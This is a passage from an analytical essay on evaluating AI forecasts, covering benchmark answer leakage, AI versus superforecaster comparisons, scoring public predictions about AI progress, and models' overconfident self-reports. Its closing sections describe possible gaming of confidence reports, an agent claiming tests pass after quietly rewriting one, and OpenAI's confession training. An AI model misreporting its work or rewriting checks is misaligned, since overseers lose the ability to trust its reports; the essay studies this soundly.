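and before the cutoff only the left-hand side is visible. A Brier score of 0.10 could come from an honest forecaster who deserves 0.10, or from one who deserves 0.20 and has gained 0.10 from leaks. Scoring more questions makes the 0.10 more precise but doesn't help to divide it. Equal scores before and after the cutoff are no reassurance either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have made up the difference.

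### Why a faint memory is worth so much

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to profit from it. Let H be the forecast that the model would have made honestly, and let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from H to Y:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Subtracting Y from both sides gives

P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y)

so the squared error is (1 − w)² times what it would have been. The fraction of the error that disappears is therefore

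1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Here is what that means for an event that happens, when the honest forecast was 40%:

| Share of the answer that leaks (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Half the leak yields three quarters of the gain. And a forecast of 70% doesn't look like cheating. It looks like good judgment.

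The gain from leakage also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. If the model would have given 95% to an event that happened, its squared error would have been only 0.0025, so even perfect recall of the outcome would barely improve its score. Leakage helps most on questions with surprising outcomes, where a skilled forecaster would also stand out.

The formula assumes that leaked information always points towards the truth, but a model might also have partly memorised a false rumour. To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy trained with outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 better than the other copy's with one document per question, and 0.063 better with 64. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest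 fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains within the margin of error, but overstated the gain on the hardest questions.

### Two ways to measure the leak

Since the scores alone can't reveal how much leaked, the tester needs some outside reference, and Zhang and Stadie propose two.

One way to detect leakage is to compare a model's error just before and just after its cutoff. General knowledge should fade gradually, so without leakage a model should do about as well on events from the week before the cutoff as on events from the week after. Memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there is a sign of leakage. This method needs an accurate cutoff date and many questions close to it, and it measures leakage only near that date. It can also overestimate leakage. In the experiment with the two copies, the jump was 0.052,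 but the true gain per question averaged only 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the outcomes in the documents were "no", so the model had learned to lean towards "no", which raised its error on questions after the cutoff.

The other reference is a second model that can't have seen the answers. Suppose the suspect model's error rises by 0.06 from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the clean model's error rises by 0.04 on the same questions. The 0.04 estimates the effect of recency, and the remaining 0.02 estimates the effect of leakage. Adding that 0.02 to the suspect model's Brier score on the earlier questions gives a corrected score. This method requires recency to affect both models equally, even if one is a better forecaster. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared a recent Qwen model with GPT-5. When they used the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo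 instead, the estimate rose to 0.055, because a weak model has little recent knowledge to lose.

Among leading models, the methods produced one clear signal, a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's error at its December 2025 cutoff, measured against forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made live. But only 60 questions lay on one side of that date, and a comparison with two other companies' models gave a smaller jump that could have been due to chance. Zhang and Stadie found nothing significant for the other models tested at their cutoffs. However, these tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more, and in some cases only those of 0.11 or more, so they could have missed smaller ones. On dated programming problems, where testers had already documented contamination, the jump method did detect it in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at each model's own cutoff and at no other date tested.

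### Copying the crowd

Testing on live questions removes all of these leaks, but a model can still copy human forecasts. For example, people on the prediction site Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the current market price can match the crowd without making its own judgment.

On ForecastBench, an AI forecaster can copy the crowd's forecast without searching for it. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and in the main competition the prompt includes the crowd's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates the score such copying would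 get. On ForecastBench's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The organisers' own models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. This comparison is a little harsh, since the price they had seen was older and slightly less accurate. A good independent forecaster would often agree with the market, so a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it, so that a system that copies the crowd scores zero.

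### How AI forecasters do on live questions

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system came from Cassi AI, with others from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering later questions. It warned that this adjustment grows less reliable with time.

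Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that improving AI systems were being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. The people who made those forecasts mostly worked alone and rarely updated them, whereas Good Judgment's superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the newer systems and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common. He wants a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for both sides.

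The institute had already listed the age of the baseline among its caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Dominus partly answers the point about different questions. ForecastBench compares the error of each forecast on a market question with the market's own error, so forecasters aren't penalized for getting harder questions. By this measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on the Brier scale and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. Adjusting for the different mix of easy and uncertain questions changes the superforecasters' figure by less than 0.001.

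This doesn't fully settle the matter, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and the method assumes that market prices in 2026 are no harder to beat than those of 2024. But it does show that the top forecasters are close together. Both margins are well below 0.05, roughly the smallest leak that Zhang and Stadie could reliably detect, so a backtest could easily rank the wrong forecaster first.

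Metaculus already runs something close to the contest that Hatch wants. In each season of its tournament for bots, ten of its Pros, people it selects for their forecasting records, answer some of the same live questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It also picks the ten bots for the comparison by their results on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared ones doesn't get a bot onto the team. The bot team's average scores against the Pros, where zero means equal accuracy, have been:

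| Season | Bot team's score | Did the Pros win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score is based on the logarithmic rule. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave 57% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 70%. A score of −0.26 would mean the two forecasts were almost identical.

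In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's report that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". The spring and summer results have made that out of date, but the best individual people still have an edge. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026, Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten. Hatch still objects that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and Good Judgment adds that the tournament's questions are all short-term.

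In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. These results fit "equal" well for the best specialized systems, and there is some support for "beat" from the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which people and bots compete directly. A bot was leading it on August 20, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted five AI systems in the top ten. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people, though he has since worked with a company that builds AI forecasters.

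In spring 2026 the bots and Pros forecast the same 99 questions, and the margin of error on the bots' score was 3.6 points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 shared questions, or thirteen seasons at that rate, and by then the bots being scored would be different.

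## How can timing, wording and revision change the verdict on a forecast of AI progress?

The questions in the last section each had a deadline and a rule for settling them. Most public forecasts about AI are instead remarks in interviews or posts on social media, so somebody has to decide afterwards what they meant. That person is often the forecaster, or a critic who expected the forecast to fail.

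### "90 percent of the code"

At an event in Washington on March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

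This forecast is more specific than most, since it gives a percentage and a window that closed around September 10, 2025. But Amodei did not say whose code he meant, what counts as writing it or how sure he was. In the same conversation, he did give a probability for another forecast, a 70 or 80% chance of AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners within about two to four years. His remark about twelve months can't turn out wrong, because he only said what may happen.

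Amodei defended the forecast twice that autumn. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, quotes both defences. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He was right that the forecast didn't imply firing them, since he had said in March that programmers would still have work to do, but 70% or 80% would fall short of what he had predicted. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this held on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer.

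The Redwood essay, written about seven months after the forecast, estimates what Anthropic's share really was. Here is how the forecast does under five readings:

| Reading | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional programming, by September 2025 | Even Anthropic was probably at about half | Wrong |
| Code merged across Anthropic, by September 2025 | About 50% | Wrong |
| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic, by September 2025 | About 90% on a minority of teams | Right |
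| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once, by September 2025 | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Too close to call |
| Code merged across Anthropic, with another year allowed | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies in 2026 | Probably right |

"Merged" code is code that engineers have accepted into a shared code base, where colleagues can use it. Redwood Research argues that most people mean something like this when they talk about how much code an engineer writes. It based its estimates partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

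The first reading is closest to what Amodei said in March, when he was talking about programming in general and didn't mention Anthropic's own code. Restricting the forecast to Anthropic is charitable, as Redwood Research says, and the last reading is more charitable still. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months from the date of the forecast, or until sometime between December 2025 and June 2026. Someone who judges the forecast today, and remembers the percentage but not the deadline, is therefore likely to give Amodei credit for it, while a critic in September 2025 would have called the same forecast a failure.

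Even if everyone agreed to count merged code, AI's share of it could rise with little change in productivity. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand. It now writes 500 by hand, and AI writes the other 500 plus 4,000 lines of charts, test pages and small tools that nobody would have bothered to make before. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team's essential output is the same. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code.

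How badly the forecast failed also depends on the probability one reads into it. Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's median was about four and a half months, and that he put roughly 65% on its happening within six. On the strict readings, that earns a Brier score of 0.42. If he instead meant that he was 90% confident it would happen within six months, the score worsens to 0.81. The essay's author claims to have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. Winning one bit on a logarithmic score means having given the actual outcome twice the probability the other forecaster did, so the author would have needed to put slightly more than 70% on failure, against the 35% implied for Amodei. But the author had not published a probability either, and was guessing what it would have been.

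In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was talking about the overall trend, where such a margin is reasonable. The same margin would excuse almost any miss on a forecast with a window of three to six months.

Redwood Research worries more about Amodei's reluctance to admit that his forecast was wrong than about the error itself. It also worries that essays like its own will discourage executives from making specific predictions. That risk is real, because a vaguer forecast would have escaped this criticism.

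### Forecasters who publish their revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI might progress from 2025 until it far exceeds human ability. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since published dated revisions of their forecasts with their reasons.

The title of AI 2027 has caused a long argument. Its authors say that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, because that is when her running total passes 50%. She sees only a 25% chance of the event happening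 by the end of 2027.

Critics reply that few readers of a detailed story called *AI 2027* would guess that its authors' medians are later than 2027. The title also gives the authors some protection. If the events happen in 2027, it will look prophetic, and if they don't, the authors can point to their medians. Publishing the probabilities limits that protection because they can be scored. A 25% forecast for the end of 2027 receives a Brier penalty of 0.06 if the events haven't happened by then and 0.56 if they have. The critics are right about the impression the title gives, although a later median does not contradict the title, as the authors say.

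Following the revisions also requires care, because the forecasts concern different milestones. A Superhuman Coder, the milestone in the original forecast, can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. An Automated Coder, which the authors adopted later, is slightly less demanding. It arrives when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. These medians come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) and from Lifland's own account of his earlier forecast:

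| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman Coder | 2032 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid 2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid 2030 |
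| April 2026 | FutureSearch | Superhuman Coder | 2031 |

FutureSearch, which helped produce the original forecast, plots the forecast changes of 2025 and 2026 on one chart as if the milestone had stayed the same. On that chart, the authors' dates drifted later during 2025 and then "snapped back". But Lifland's later date was for an easier milestone, which should arrive sooner, so his change from 2030 to early 2032 understates how much his expected pace of AI progress had slowed.

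The reasons for the move in April 2026 are public. The forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change is a judgement about what the milestone requires, and it shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at the new rate, out of a total shift of about a year and a half.

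Later in 2026 the authors moved their dates slightly earlier again and clarified what the dates mean. They said they would now forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible and no government stepped in to slow it. Some of them had already been assuming this, but they had not made it clear. The condition makes the forecasts more useful to someone deciding whether to regulate AI, but harder to score, because if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

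### Marking one's own work

*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 that its authors graded in early 2026. For each quantity they calculated a pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means as fast as predicted and 50% means half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% and judged most predictions without numbers to be on track.

A pace of 65% means that progress is moving at 65% of the predicted speed, not that 65% of the predictions were right. In the scenario, Superhuman Coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, they would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. The error sounds large as a percentage, but it delays this milestone by a year.

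The figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the paper averaged by category to keep that topic from dominating, and got the lower figure. Averaging all fifteen equally gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The choice is to the paper's credit, but a grader who wanted a higher figure could have chosen differently.

One critic objected that the overall figure obscured the most important number. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the authors had given that speed-up a pace of only 17%, while predictions about benchmarks and data centres raised the overall figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that the 17% came mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting point. They now thought AI had been speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario, but that the speed-up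 had since grown about as fast as they expected. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and the authors themselves estimated where it started, where it stood a year later and how well their prediction had done.

When they graded the scenario again later in 2026, the pace had risen to between 70 and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the comparison, so the change of questions may explain part of the rise. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become to the public. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may well be right, though forecasters rarely look for a better measure after a success.

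Predictions without numbers leave even more room for interpretation. The scenario said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters list this as a possible counterexample, but they had excluded incidents that users provoke, and users had provoked only some of Grok's behaviour.

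FutureSearch's own comparison of *AI 2027* with the news shows how generous a sympathetic reader can be. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" inside the leading laboratory lose their positions in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this to the US government's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge later blocked. The theme is similar, but the scenario is about individual employees, while the news was about a whole company and came a year earlier. A much closer match is the scenario's model that becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this had happened with its Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many of the story's details were right. A story with hundreds of details will match some of two years' news by luck, and a fair count would need a list of the details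 written before the news arrived.

The grades of *AI 2027* have these weaknesses, but readers can dispute the grades in detail only because its authors published the predictions, the calculations and most of the embarrassing results. Outsiders can redo the average, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for the 90% forecast.

### When a change of mind is reasonable

Forecasters who revise often can look either diligent or fickle, and one way to tell the two apart is to check whether their revisions are predictable. A rational forecaster can't predict which way her own forecast will move on average. If she says 50% today but expects to say 60% next month, she already has reason to say 60%.

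This has a consequence for how much her forecasts should move in total. Let p be her probability now and p + d her probability after some news. She doesn't know d, but its average is zero. Measure her uncertainty by p(1−p), the Brier loss she expects, which is zero once the outcome is known. After the news it is

(p + d)(1 − p − d) = p(1−p) + d(1−2p) − d².

The middle term averages to zero. So on average her uncertainty falls by exactly the average of d², the squared change in her forecast. Adding up every revision until the question resolves, when no uncertainty is left, gives

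average sum of squared changes = p(1−p), with p her first forecast.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this identity into a test. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and goes to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% again and finally to 100% when the event happens. Her changes are 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.31. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that total should average 0.25, so she moved more than expected.

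That doesn't prove she did anything wrong, because the identity holds only for averages. Suppose a rational forecaster starts at 50% and hears one piece of news, which moves her to 80% or 20% with equal chance. If she moves to 80%, the event happens four times in five, and her total movement is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. One time in five it doesn't happen, and her total movement is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. If she moves to 20%, the numbers are the same with the outcomes reversed. Her average movement is therefore 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.25, which matches the identity, even though no single path gives 0.25.

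If a forecaster's movement averages 0.31 over many questions on which she started at 50%, she is probably overreacting to news or changing her number for no reason. If paths vary as much as in this example, it would take about 64 independent questions for an average of 0.31 to be two standard errors above the expected 0.25. An average well below 0.25 would suggest that she responds too slowly. The average must include questions on which the event didn't happen. Questions about AI are seldom independent, since one impressive model can move the forecasts on all of them in the same week.

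The test needs the probability of a fixed event at each date. The medians from *AI 2027* can't be used as they stand, because the milestone changed and because a median date behaves differently from a probability. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within five years is 41%. If it doesn't happen in the first year, the chance that it happens in the remaining four is 34%. The forecaster will therefore lower her forecast nine times out of ten, and her expected date will move later each time. In the tenth case the event happens and the forecast rises to 100%, so the average revised forecast is still 41% (0.9 × 34% + 0.1 × 100%). A forecaster who keeps pushing back her date may therefore be updating rationally.

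Lifland's forecast moved from 2030 to early 2032 and back to mid 2030 within a year. He may have overreacted, or he may have responded sensibly to a slow year followed by a fast few months. If he and Kokotajlo gave their probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2029 at every update, anyone could eventually start to check whether they overreact. A proper test would need many more forecasters or questions, because these two read the same evidence and discuss it with each other.

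### Grok 5 and Claude Opus 5.5

On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI's upcoming Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but that Grok 5 could overtake it within months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the time as perhaps two or three months.

In August 2025 Musk posted that Grok 5 would be out by the end of that year and would be "crushingly good", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large it Could Redefine Who Controls Real-Time Knowledge*. By November 2025 the target was the first quarter of 2026. On December 7, 2026 the model was still unreleased. Some slippage is normal, but a delay of nearly a year past the first deadline suggests that Musk predicts release dates that are too early.

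His claims about what the model will achieve have also changed. In November 2025 he gave Grok 5 about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level ability in all areas. In September 2026, when asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that it would be Grok 5, as 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports. A short reply on social media may not be a considered forecast, but a reader who saw only that reply would not know he had earlier put the chance at about 10%.

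To make the November forecast scorable, somebody has to settle four things while the outcome is still unknown.

A forecast about "passing" Opus 5.5 needs a stated measure, since the word could mean almost anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a July post in which Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" without saying which Opus. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Agentic Index of how well models use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. In August it gave Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 the same score, 59, and Musk publicised the tie (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026)). A month later he rated the newer Grok 4.7 as roughly equal to Opus 5.0, so the index seems fairly close to his own judgement, and it would be hard for him to reject it as the measure later.

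The scores should come from a source independent of the forecaster. CursorBench, a coding test, would be a poor choice because Musk's firm had bought its maker, Cursor, by July. Grok 4.6 led the test in August with 70.8%, against 70.0% for Opus 5, according to figures reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). That result may be fair, but Musk's own company would still be deciding whether his forecast was right.

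The generous reading of "two or three months" puts the deadline at February 10, 2027. Artificial Analysis may need time to test a new model, so the question can require the model to be released by that day and scored within the following two weeks.

The question also needs to define "Grok 5". In April, Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. xAI can therefore give the name to whichever model does well, or withhold it. The question can't prevent this, but it can count a missing Grok 5 as a "no". It also has to name Opus 5.5, so that a newer Claude model doesn't affect the result.

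The result might read: "Will xAI release a model called Grok 5 to the public by February 10, 2027, and will Artificial Analysis give it a higher Agentic Index score than Claude Opus 5.5 by February 24, comparing each model's best listed setting on the same version of the index?" A tie or a missing score for Grok 5 counts as "no". If Artificial Analysis withdraws the index or never scores Opus 5.5, the question is void.

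Musk gave no probability, and only he can supply his, but others can give their own. On the day of his forecast, even Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), and in early December several versions of it were still in beta testing. A sceptic who gave Grok 5 a 30% chance of coming out in time, and a 60% chance of winning if it did, would give the forecast an 18% chance of coming true. If Musk said 80%, his Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.64 for a "no" and 0.04 for a "yes", while the sceptic's would be 0.03 and 0.67. A second question with the same wording and a deadline in August 2027 would show whether a "no" in February meant that Musk was wrong about the model or only about the date.

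## How reliable are AI models' predictions and reports about themselves?

People who make public forecasts about AI often leave out the probability, but a language model will give one whenever a user asks. It will also judge its finished work and describe how it did the work. Anyone with the right answer can check these claims, but in everyday use hardly anyone has it, and users often ask the model for that reason.

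A self-report can be a forecast of success before a task, a judgement of success afterwards, or an account of what the model did. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) describes a task that the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved in 1 of 32 attempts. The model had forecast a sensible 18% chance of success, but when it reviewed its attempts, it marked 31 of them as successes.

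### Forecasts before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt each one. They turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before forecasting its success. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

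In October 2026 Suvarna and colleagues reported results for newer models on terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems or repairs code by typing commands. Each model saw only the task description before giving its probability. GLM-5.2 is a leading open model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Adding the reported overconfidence to each success rate gives these approximate forecasts:

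| Model | Success on TBLite | Average forecast | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

Qwen3.5-9B solved fewer tasks than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks but forecast more successes, so a user who relied on the forecasts to choose between them would pick the worse model. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

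On the easier benchmark, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and about 0.30 and 0.40 for the two small models. Always predicting each model's average success rate, regardless of the task, would have scored better, at about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. This requires knowing the averages, but anyone who has kept a record of each model's past work knows them.

### Judgements afterwards

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. A second agent, running on the same model, then read each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. This reviewer could look through the code but not see the test results.

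GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, and its reviewer gave an average probability of success of 73%. The figures were 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 22% and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 77% is an average judgement of finished work, although the paper's abstract describes it as a prediction. Gemini's forecasts before the work began averaged 99%. A forecaster who always said 99% about tasks with a 22% success rate would have a Brier score of 0.76, compared with 0.17 for one who always said 22%.

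Seeing the finished work did not make the agents noticeably better at telling successes from failures. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed task, GPT's reviewer gave the successful one the higher probability 58% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT's forecasts from before the work and 50% for guessing. The other two models showed the same pattern, but 100 tasks are too few to establish such small differences. One possible explanation is that reviewers give higher probabilities to code that looks plausible, even when it is wrong. Before one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success because of uncertainty about the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer gave the tidy-looking solution an 82% chance, but it failed.

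Asking a different model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models' predictions before the task agreed on whether success was more likely than not, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Claude's reviewer lowered its estimated chance of success by 16 points on changes that failed and 8 points on changes that worked, so it may have been finding real faults, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT's reviewer lowered its estimates by about the same amount on both. For GPT, applying a standard statistical correction to the original estimates worked far better than the instruction.

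It is less clear whether models notice that a task is going wrong while they work on it. Kaddour and colleagues had an agent watch Claude work. The agent's confidence fell during 97% of the tasks, but by similar amounts whether Claude succeeded or failed. Barkan and colleagues instead asked the working agent how confident it was, on 500 other software tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments used different Claude models and different observers.

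Models also overstate their progress in simulated physical tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models each control a simulated body through 100 tasks, mostly household ones. The simulator sometimes made an action fail, such as by dropping an object the body was holding. Late in the tasks, the models overstated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. In one task that involved eating bread, a model picked up and ate an eggplant, then reported progress with 96% confidence.

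All eight models judged the final result more accurately after a task than before it, although they still tended to overstate it. For every model and type of report, higher confidence went with a better chance of being right, though the link was very weak for one model's reports on single steps. Rescaling each model's confidence to fit its results on other tasks reduced the calibration error in every case, so an inflated confidence estimate can still be useful to someone with enough past results to correct it.

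### When would overconfidence be gaming?

None of these results shows that a model is gaming its record, because a model may overestimate its chances simply by estimating badly. Gaming would mean that the model's estimate depends on the benefit of reporting it, as it does for a forecaster who gains from sounding confident.

A tester could check whether a payoff affects a model's forecasts by changing the payoff while keeping the task the same. The tester could tell the model in one condition that any task it gives itself less than a 70% chance of completing will go to a rival model, and in another that it will keep every task regardless of its forecast. If many forecasts move to just above 70% only in the first condition, the payoff is affecting them. Another sign would be a model that forecasts a 90% chance of success but declines a bet that would be worth taking at 60%.

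In an experiment that bears on this second sign, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying an imaginary $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices roughly matched those of someone who believed the inflated forecasts. This points to error rather than bluffing, although each model gave its forecast and decision together and may just have kept the two consistent.

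Claude Sonnet 3.5's results are harder to interpret. By the fifth contract, it had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, but its forecasts remained far too high. Barkan and colleagues attribute the gap to risk aversion, but a model would behave the same way if its stated forecasts no longer matched the estimates it acted on. Changing the size of the loss could help separate the two explanations, since a risk-averse model should become less cautious when it has less to lose.

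Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether reviewers favoured their own model's work. GPT's reviewer favoured GPT's work by 23 percentage points, but Gemini's reviewer rated GPT's work 19 points higher than Gemini's. Both reviewers were overconfident about every model's work, so favouritism can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

Training may still make these reports overconfident, even if the model doesn't intend it. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), some training datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. A model trained on enough of them could learn to sound confident the same way it learns to be polite.

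### Rewarding a model for confessing

When a model reports what it did, leaving something out is a bigger danger than overconfidence. For example, a coding agent may report that all the tests pass without mentioning that it rewrote one of them.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output after its main answer, which OpenAI calls a confession. A system message prompts the model to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and note any doubts. A separate model scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

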